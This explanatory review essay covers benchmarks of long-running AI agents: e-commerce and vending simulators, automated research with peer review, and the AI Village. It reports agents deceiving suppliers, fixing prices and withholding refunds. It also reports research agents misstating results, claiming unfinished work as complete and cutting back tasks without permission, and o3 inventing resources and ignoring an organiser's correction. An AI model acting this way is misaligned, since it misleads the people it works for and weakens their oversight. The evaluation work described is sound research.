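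Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt: four with Qwen3.5-Plus and two each with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before any revenue had cleared. Across all runs, agents were overdrawn on 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent had enough money in its wallet to cover the shortfall but hadn't moved it.

Keeping a large cash reserve is safe but slows growth. Three models never let their bank balance fall below ¥15,000, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most kept the smallest average reserves.

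### Six measures beside the total

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425. Claude Fable 5 came second with about ¥805,000, and Qwen3.5-Plus came last with about ¥1,100. Fan and colleagues also rank the 18 models on six other measures:

| Capability | Measure | Best model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Share of the possible saving won | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.811 | 0.672 |
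| Avoiding fraud | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.12% | 18.48% |
| Solvency | Largest fall in assets, as a share of their peak | GLM 5.2 (high), 0.127 | 0.278 |
| Efficiency | Profit per tool call | Claude Fable 5, ¥479 | ¥363 |
| Execution | Percentage points that high pricing adds to returns | Qwen3.7-Max, −0.05 | 4.46 |
| Learning | Overpayment on repeat orders, compared with chance | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, 0.834 | 1.217 |

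The bargaining score for a deal is

(market price − price paid) / (market price − supplier's minimum)

Accepting Ridge Express's first offer would score 49.94/98.48, or about 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.811, which would mean paying about ¥120 for the same product. Kimi K2.6, the weakest bargainer, averaged 0.596, which would mean paying about ¥141.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of 18 models on avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished in the middle on profit. Being cheated isn't very expensive in this simulator, because inflated prices stay within the range that honest suppliers charge and short deliveries still bring most of the goods. A model that trades on a large scale can absorb the losses. The exact fraud ranks are also uncertain, because for 15 of the 18 models the standard deviation of the share of spending lost to fraud was larger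 than the average.

The learning measure covers 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier. For each one, Fan and colleagues calculate how much more the agent paid than the best price it had already won. They compare the average with what it would have been had the same prices come in random order. An agent that pays ¥140, then ¥130, then ¥120 scores below 1, and one that pays the same prices in reverse order scores above 1.

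Sixteen models scored above 1, so they showed no clear gain from experience. Fifteen of them did worse than the random order by more than two standard deviations, so their prices tended to get worse. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below 1, but only the Qwen model was clearly better than chance.

Fan and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lack of learning but can't tell from their data which ones apply. The scaffold may have deleted the earlier price, the agent may not have written it down, or the model may not have reasoned well about its own records, since its training doesn't continue during the year. Only 2.1% of the agents' tool calls involved their notes.

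Most of the authors work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team built four of the 18 models. One of the four ranks first on profit among the models the authors classify as open-weight (those anyone can download), and first among all 18 on a learning measure the authors designed. Another finished last overall, so the benchmark doesn't favor every Qwen model. The code is public and the rules are fixed, so outsiders can check the results. Until someone does, the learning result deserves more caution than the others.

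### Where the money went

Fan and colleagues also wrote rules to detect ten common mistakes and applied them to every run. Bankruptcies usually resulted from unsold stock. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores in January, couldn't sell enough of its stock, and went bankrupt in May. It had to keep paying to store the unsold goods, and an agent that clears out stock when closing a store gets back only 10% of the purchase price.

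Agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. The simulator doesn't identify which supplier sent a bad batch, so the agent has to infer it. Most agents approached fraudulent suppliers about equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol placed an order after 31.7% of those approaches and Claude Opus 4.7 after only 4.0%.

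They also repeated their research. About a third of the 2,180 searches for products and suppliers were identical to an earlier search in the same run. These repeats wasted an average of only 83 simulated minutes per run, so they are better evidence of poor record-keeping than of why profits were low.

The models rarely changed prices, even though demand shifted with the seasons and promotions. Fewer than 1% of their tool calls changed a price, and half the models did this fewer than three times a year on average.

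Fan and colleagues found little support for some popular explanations of failure. Frequent opening and closing of stores was about as common in good years as in bad ones. Models that joined more promotions ended up richer, but there was no sign that neglecting events explained the losses. Growth slowed after the first quarter and then stayed flat, but businesses didn't generally collapse late in the year.

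Every model made at least five of the ten mistakes, and the models that made fewer didn't make more money. Developers can therefore use a list of mistakes to see what to fix, but they can't reliably estimate from it how much money a fix would bring in.

### Fixed tasks and an unlimited goal in one game

An agent can end the year with little money because it lacks basic skills or because it chooses badly what to do with them. Business simulators usually set only an open-ended goal, which makes these two causes hard to tell apart. The *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) sets both open-ended goals and benchmark tasks. The agent writes Python code to play Factorio, a video game in which the player mines raw materials and builds automated factories.

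In one setting, the agent gets fixed resources and a specific thing to build, which tests whether it can build a production line when told to. In the other, it has to build the largest factory it can on a new map, and it also has to decide when to stop making simple goods and invest in better equipment. The score in this second setting is based on the value of what the factory makes and has no upper limit.

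In the fixed tasks, the models of early 2025 showed promising skills over a few steps but were poor at working out what had gone wrong. In the open game, some found improvements, such as electric drills, that made the factory grow faster, but they didn't manage complex automation such as making electronic circuits. Weak spatial reasoning held them back in both settings.

An agent that can't build a working circuit factory when asked won't build one on its own initiative, so part of the failure at the open-ended goal came from lack of skill. The comparison can't show how large that part was, because the fixed tasks also supply resources that the agent has to gather for itself in the open game. A closer comparison would give the agent the same factory and resources in both settings and change only whether someone tells it what to build next.

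### Skill, luck and willingness to cheat

One objection to a final balance is that it mixes business skill with luck and willingness to cheat. E-Commerce Bench removes much of the luck, because two runs with exactly the same actions end with the same amount of money. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in the results come entirely from the agents.

The agents' own choices vary by chance, so results can differ widely even in the same market. Qwen3.7-Max ended one year with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. GPT-5.5 averaged about ¥702,000 over five runs, two of which went bankrupt in January. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million, not far below GPT-5.6 Sol. The average hides this difference between runs, which would matter a great deal to an investor. All the runs also used the same suppliers and calendar of events, so a strategy that suits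 this market might do worse in another.

Separate measures are better at distinguishing skills. For instance, they can show that a model bargains well but keeps too little cash. But they don't simply add up to profit. The execution measure counts returns caused by high prices as a fault, even though high prices can be worth the extra returns. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-worst execution score and the highest profit. The bargaining measure ignores the size of each order and leaves out the 10.9% of negotiations that agents abandoned.

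The six measures include how often suppliers cheated the agent, but none covers the agent's own honesty. The design makes lying to suppliers less profitable than in Vending-Bench, because an invented quote can't change the price and the platform deducts refunds automatically. The balance is therefore a cleaner measure of business skill, but it is less useful for testing what an agent will do when dishonesty is profitable.

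Vending-Bench leaves more room for dishonesty, which its score doesn't reveal, so evaluators have to read the logs. A model that ignores a refund it owes raises its balance by that amount, so some of the money on the leaderboard probably comes from conduct that a real owner would forbid. It's hard to say how much. Andon Labs found no deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.8 apart from price-fixing, and it earned less than Opus 4.7, which did deceive. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine empty and fell for scams, so its lower earnings can't be attributed to honesty alone. Fable 5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

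Evaluators could estimate how much misconduct affects the average balance by running the same model with and without an instruction not to lie, fix prices or withhold refunds. They would also need to check the logs to see whether the agent obeyed.

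## Spending time and compute on open research questions

An agent in a business simulation can check its bank balance to see how it is doing. A research agent also spends resources, usually time, computing power and model fees, but it may have no comparable measure of whether it is spending them well.

Some research tasks give the agent a number to improve. An agent that has to make a program run faster can try a change, time the program, and keep the change if it helped. But an agent that has to find out whether a model can warn its users when it becomes unreliable must first decide what evidence would settle the question. It also has to decide how much to collect and when to give up on an approach.

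### Research with a score to improve

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution, such as slow code for a graphics chip, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. A verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. Every model attempted every task three times, and the model fees came to about $100,000.

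The agents were good at carrying out their ideas. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on a measure of how reliably their changes produced working, correct results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average task score, at 0.739. The gap in average score between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237, but it fell to 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only the best of the three attempts. The weaker models could often find good solutions, but less consistently.

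Few of the ideas were new. Of the 252 best solutions (one for each model on each task), 111 combined several established techniques, 16 exploited quirks in the scoring, and only three used a novel approach. A language model sorted the solutions first, and the researchers checked only those it had labelled novel, so they could remove solutions wrongly labelled novel but couldn't find new ideas the model had missed. The tasks also gave agents no reason to prefer a new method to a familiar one, so the result is weak evidence about what agents could invent if asked to.

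A score also limits the damage from a bad decision, because the agent can see the score fall and return to an earlier version. Six of the seven models finished their runs with, on average, at least 93% of their best score. An agent working on an open question has no such score to check.

### AI-written papers under peer review

Scientists use peer review to judge research that has no metric, and some developers have submitted AI-written papers to it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two successes. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology's Zochi system had a paper accepted at a leading language-processing conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

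These cases show that an AI-written paper can pass peer review, but not how often. Reviewers' decisions vary a lot. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce. If each cost $9 and had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would spend $180 and have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. The developer could then report the success without disclosing the rejections.

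In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, gave Claude's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it would give an average human submission to ICLR, a leading conference.

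AI reviewers scored the papers lower when they could also see the code and logs. Claude's average fell by 0.85 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.42. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the agents' files themselves and found reported results that didn't match the files in 5% of GPT-5.4's papers, 31% of Claude's and 77% of Kimi's. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

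The Stanford tool was also poor at separating good human-written papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. The comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted, but a gap of 0.25 points would make the tool a poor guide regardless.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

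### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the question well enough to spot such problems. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result.

The evaluation began with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Because neither was public, the agent couldn't have looked up the findings or learned them in training. The researchers wrote out their research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be large enough.

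One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's internal weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when the model became much less accurate on new data, and it had to use something specific to this kind of model.

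A Claude Opus 4.8 agent worked on each question in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone app experiment. Each agent had $3,000 of API credit (money for using the model), separate credit for chips for running AI experiments, its own virtual machine and web access. The agents could check their remaining money and time at any point. The original deadline was 120 hours, but both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them another 24 hours.

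The agents could also get criticism as they worked. The scaffold included a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and the team also told the agents to use three outside AI reviewing tools. After the agents finished, the original authors reviewed the papers as they would for a conference.

### Two rejections

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN |
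|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (Reject) | 1/6 (Strong Reject) |

The TabPFN paper tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found its choice of traits and measures hard to justify. For instance, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of that trait, which could make the method look better than it was.

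The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced finished documents without human help. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. People had to solve only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

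The papers also contained a few results that interested the reviewers. One agent found that a model trained on the style of harmful answers could learn that style without starting to give harmful advice. Africa thought this was significant because earlier work would lead researchers to expect the model to give harmful advice as well.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa's review remarks in passing that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is a little unfair because the agent never saw that paper. But many of the criticisms don't depend on the reviewer's preferences. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

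### Money and time left over

Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, even though the logs show that they checked their budgets often. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Leaving money unspent is sensible if the work is finished or if more work wouldn't improve it. Neither agent could reasonably believe its work was finished. The possibility that more work wouldn't have helped is harder to rule out, but a researcher with a rejected paper and $1,800 left would normally try something else.

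Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents had a poor sense of how much they could do in an hour. Models learn from text written by people, who might need a day to revise a paper, whereas an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The same problem has come up in other tests, such as PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

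The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the opposite mistake. At about $21 an hour, the $3,000 budget would have lasted the full six days. GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $60 an hour and ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money trying different hypotheses and began to test a promising one at a larger scale only when the budget was nearly gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for only a couple of drafts.

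### Weak tests and early commitment

In trial runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents in the main experiment to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The instruction had little effect. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it committed to a paper about why the alarm couldn't work and never changed course.

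Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas poorly, relying on small datasets, often ones they had written or altered themselves, and treating a failed test as a refutation.

Suppose an idea is right, but a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. An agent that drops any idea after one failed experiment will drop this one 70% of the time. The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas and worked down. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

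The personality agent made one bold attempt near the end, using the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method. The method failed decisively, and the agent reported the failure. The TabPFN agent might have chosen a negative result partly because the task required a paper and didn't allow it to say it had found nothing worth publishing. But neither point explains why the agents made their main choices so early.

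### Criticism and instructions

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision. It often raised the same complaints that the human experts made later. For instance, the AI review called the personality traits "hand-picked", and Africa made the same criticism.

The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This made the papers more accurate, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations honestly. But adding caveats doesn't fix an experiment that was too small or used the wrong data. The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, which Kirgis and colleagues think was part of the problem.

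The agents also gave too much weight to praise. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues had found very poor at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, recommended accepting early drafts. The other tools were far more critical, but both agents cited the favourable review in their final reports.

If AI reviewers could reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

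Over several days, the agents also stopped following explicit instructions. They acknowledged the rule about exploration early on but later ignored it. Both exceeded the length limits for the paper and its abstract. The team had bought each agent a $60 review from the strongest outside tool, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that instructions got lost when the scaffold summarised old material to make room for new.

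### Judgment, creativity or lock-in

Members of the research team read the same logs and disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed a lack of creativity, because the agents couldn't think of a new approach after the first ones failed. Others blamed bad reasoning or poor judgment about what counts as evidence. A third explanation was epistemic lock-in, meaning the agents had reached a conclusion early and could no longer take criticism of it seriously.

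The paper's phrase "creative problem solving" describes what the task required but doesn't explain why the agents couldn't do it. Some of the core team had already said publicly that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into superintelligence soon. They acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

One way to test these explanations is to give a fresh copy of the same model the experimental results without the first agent's interpretations. The fresh copy should do better if the first agent was locked in, but not if the model lacks ideas. The agents in the study could have tried this themselves by starting a subagent with an empty memory, but they rarely did.

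Li and colleagues ran a test like this on their tasks. About halfway through a run, they erased everything the agent had learned except its current solution, then compared its next solution with the one it produced with its memory intact. Memory helped six of the seven models on average, although it sometimes preserved a wrong conclusion or kept an agent working on a poor solution. So an agent's history doesn't usually hold it back when it can use a score to correct its mistakes. The same experiment on an open research question could show whether this depends on having a score.

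### Whether the scaffold was to blame

Another possibility is that Opus 4.8 was capable of the research but its scaffold, OpenClaw, limited it. Before the runs, the team asked its 12 collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix the problem if the agent failed to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. OpenClaw also had a serious bug that made sessions crash. Even after the team's repair, the agent lost some of its accumulated context in each crash. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other.

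Kirgis and colleagues doubt that these resets mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of them and failed in the same ways. That isn't a strong argument, because the runs were on different questions and the one with more resets scored lower.

The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol is a better reply. It used OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, with the same time and API budgets. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, made no original contribution, and produced badly formatted figures. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one way, by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings.

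This makes it unlikely that faults specific to OpenClaw caused the failures. A better scaffold might still help, especially since the team spent less time refining this one. Changing the scaffold may also have affected how the agent handled its budget, because an agent that can't stop early can't leave money unspent in the same way.

Other evidence suggests that scaffolds affect consistency more than peak performance. Li and colleagues ran three models in different scaffolds, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. They also had Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold. The new version included instructions for agents to save their best result and, after every five changes, to consider whether they needed a different approach. In one task, the agent responded by rewriting its program in a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. But the new scaffold did not clearly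 improve scores on unrelated kinds of task.

Before their main runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold. Much like the research agents, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the changes didn't fix the main problems.

### Making open problems gradable

A shadow evaluation takes days of expert time for each paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to use experts' knowledge without having them read every submission. They asked ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also listed conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

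A good paper must meet all these conditions, but a paper that meets them might still be dull. Checking them is much easier than judging whether a paper is good science, and nobody needs to know the answer to the research question in advance.

The benchmark has 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half have no single number to improve. In one of these, the agent must determine how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' conditions into detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 corrections to them. The agents could read all the conditions before they started. They had no time limit, and if an agent stopped before finishing, the scaffold restarted it up to five times.

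Each submission has to pass three checks:

1. Integrity: the paper doesn't claim work that the agent didn't do, and its numbers match the logs.
2. Completeness: the agent has supplied the paper, code and records that the task requires.
3. Success: the work meets the scientific conditions that the scientist set.

Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions. None passed all three checks. Only one was complete, and 114 failed on integrity. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, the numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent reported unfinished work as finished in 68.

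The newest models did much better on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, never passed it.

The overall score of zero is partly due to strict marking, because a submission fails if it misses a single condition. GPT-6 Astra satisfied about 84% of the conditions on completeness and success. If a problem had 20 such conditions and the agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions within each check, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 problems on integrity, eight on completeness and four on success.

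In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. Without these records, a reader can't tell whether the agent chose its analysis after it saw the results. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets set by the scientist, a problem that better record-keeping wouldn't fix.

### Whether the papers were dishonest

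Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed the integrity check as "not honest". That seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the integrity check on all 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*.

The studies used different standards. A number that doesn't match the log fails the integrity check, even if the mismatch is a careless copying error that makes the paper look worse. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that helped the agent's case. They had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results. Without that instruction, some of those errors might have reached the final papers.

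Carelessness can't easily explain everything, though. Nine of Opus 4.8's 15 submissions claimed work the agent hadn't completed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a related pattern from a study of ten models in Claude Code, where 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

An agent may come to believe such a message because it checks its own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 of the runs and found this problem in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that used the program's list of experiments. The checker reported that all 41 were complete, and the agent never noticed that four planned experiments weren't on the list.

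In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for modelling materials missed its data-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test whether the method transferred. The agent reported both results accurately but stopped trying to improve the method.

In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower aim. Human researchers often do this too, and it can be sensible when the original plan proves impractical. But the scientist had asked for specific work, and the agents had no deadline that would have justified doing less.

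Longer runs didn't seem to produce better results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and met 52% of the conditions on completeness and success, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and met 75%. That comparison mostly reflects differences between the models, but Lee and colleagues also compared each agent's longer and shorter runs and found no clear difference in how many conditions it met. An agent that stops early might do better by continuing, but only if it used the extra time to fix what was wrong.

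### How reliable the automatic judge is

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. It graded each one four times, and a condition counted as met only if it passed at least three times. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra because, on a sample of 52 submissions, its four gradings gave the same overall result 86.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Consistent grades can still be wrong, so they also compared its verdicts with those of the scientists.

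Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate points, then checked whether the conditions covered each point and whether the judge agreed:

| What the scientist assessed | Points raised | Covered by the conditions | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its aim | 41 | 100% | 100% |
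| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge was therefore reliable on what the scientists had specified in advance, but much less reliable on the quality of the work. For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how that research had motivated the new method. The judge had given the paper full credit for the summaries.

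The comparison mostly tests whether the judge detects faults that scientists find. A judge that gave almost everything a failing grade would also do well on it, so the agreement is weaker evidence that all 114 integrity failures were real.

The scientists also read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes on integrity come only from its own grading. Models can give higher grades to work that resembles their own, which may account for some of GPT-6 Astra's lead. A second judge, or a few of the scientists, could check its 15 papers with fairly little effort.

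### Choosing which experiment to run

The agents in the shadow evaluations had good ideas but chose badly among them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examines that choice directly with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent read a recent language-processing paper and proposed five small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. For each experiment, it set a threshold the result would have to pass and estimated the chance of passing. It then ranked the five. A separate agent tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

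The agents proposed 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The judges considered 73 of the 194 non-obvious and beyond the scope of the original paper. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of those 73, so lack of creativity may be less of a problem for them than for earlier models. Different agents still had many of the same ideas. For one paper, all eight agents that used the four larger models wrote the same experiment first.

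They were much worse at choosing. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. The agents had spent time reading code and searching the literature, but their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals.

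Spending more on each set of proposals didn't clearly help either. Kanke compared single agents with teams in which two agents made proposals, one criticised them and one chose the final five. Teams cost an average of $23.90 per paper and single agents $15.30, but the teams' proposals weren't measurably better overall.

AI models judged both the value and the originality of the experiments, and two of the three auditors were also being tested. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. They might rank them more carefully if only one could run.

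## Pursuing goals among real people

Many jobs people might give an agent involve the public, whereas the customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula and an agent working on a research question may never contact anyone outside its project. An agent that can send emails and post online can ask people for help, but it can also mislead or annoy them. Nobody gives it a complete list of what it owns, so it may make plans that depend on money or a phone it doesn't have. Other agents working with it may also accept its mistakes as fact.

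Two long-running projects have tested agents under these conditions. The AI Village gives a group of agents one goal after another. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs have kept an agent in a single job, running a small shop for Anthropic's staff.

### How the AI Village works

The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews its first nine months, in which 19 models worked on 16 goals. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours, and at first the agents worked two hours each weekday. Every agent has a computer, access to the group chat, and a Google account for email and documents. Most agents use the computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

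About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, then starts a new session from those notes. Binksmith explains that the notes carry over from one goal to the next, and that the agent has to shorten them when they get too long. If the agent leaves out that it has a Twitter account, it may never post there again.

In the early months, anyone watching could write to the agents in the chat. Some viewers coached them through CAPTCHAs or reminded them that they had no money, while others encouraged them to look at pictures of cats. The organisers closed the chat in the summer of 2025 to see what the agents would do by themselves.

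### What the agents achieved

The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 38 days, according to the project timeline from AI Digest, which runs the Village. They then decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, but not the 100 planned, to hear the story and vote on how it should continue. Later in the year, with the chat closed, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

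It is harder to say how much of this was due to the agents' skill. During the event, Claude Opus 4 tried to order cheese pizza, and a few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived. They came from a nearby running group that happened to have some left over. A verifier that checked only whether the guests got pizza would have credited the agent.

The Village's audience creates a similar problem. People who followed the agents' progress gave most of the charity money, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), and viewers were often customers for the agents' later projects. The totals therefore depend on both how entertaining people found the experiment and how good the agents were at fundraising and selling.

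The number of people recruited for the experiment is also a poor measure of its quality. The agents designed the experiment to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, but they included no control condition, so the answers from those 39 people couldn't settle the question.

### Resources that didn't exist

The event took more than a month to organise, partly because OpenAI's o3 made up resources the agents needed. o3 first looked for a venue with a budget that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue by email before learning that the price was $7,500. When the agents wanted to phone a library, Opus 4 recognised that it couldn't make calls and Sonnet 3.7 asked the organisers to do it, but o3 insisted that it had a phone. After 20 days, the organisers told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park.

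Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which it had also made up. It told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty document with a suitable name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Viewers told them several times that there had never been a list, but they kept searching. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own inbox and produced one made up of the other agents and the help desk.

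Tekofsky estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, about a sixth of its time on the whole goal. Most of that time was lost because the other agents tended to accept o3's claims and copy them into their own notes, where nothing distinguished them from other facts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors are hard to remove later. During a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against the record of its actions, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left.

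Useful information spreads in the same way. When the agents competed to play computer games, some switched to games that others said they were doing well at, and scored higher as a result. In repeat runs without the shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried.

An evaluator could test for this kind of credulity with a bounded task, by planting a message about a nonexistent file and measuring how long an agent searches before it concludes that the file doesn't exist. But this test is obvious only after someone has seen the failure. Benchmark designers usually supply everything a task requires, which gives an agent little reason to invent a budget. Most benchmarks also test one agent at a time, so a false belief can't spread to other agents.

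### Drifting away from the goal

In August 2025, the organisers asked seven agents to complete as many games as they could in a week. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that o3 spent nearly all of that week looking for a spreadsheet it believed it had worked on during the agents' previous break. It never found the spreadsheet, which probably didn't exist. On the first day, the organisers told o3 to follow the goal. It played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would continue, and went back to searching.

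The agent's notes suggest this happened because o3 had added the new goal to its memory but hadn't deleted the old items from its to-do list, so it later treated them as current work. OpenAI's models in general also tended to drift into spreadsheets. GPT-5 spent a day and a half of the same five-day contest making a score sheet and trying to share it.

It isn't always clear what counts as drift, because an open-ended goal leaves the agent to decide what would help. A contest does need a score sheet, for example. When the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, the agents wrote documents for about ten days until someone told them to start the tasks, according to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, a summary written by a language model. They may have been procrastinating, or taking the instruction to design a benchmark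 seriously. The case of o3 is clearer because it had agreed to follow a direct correction.

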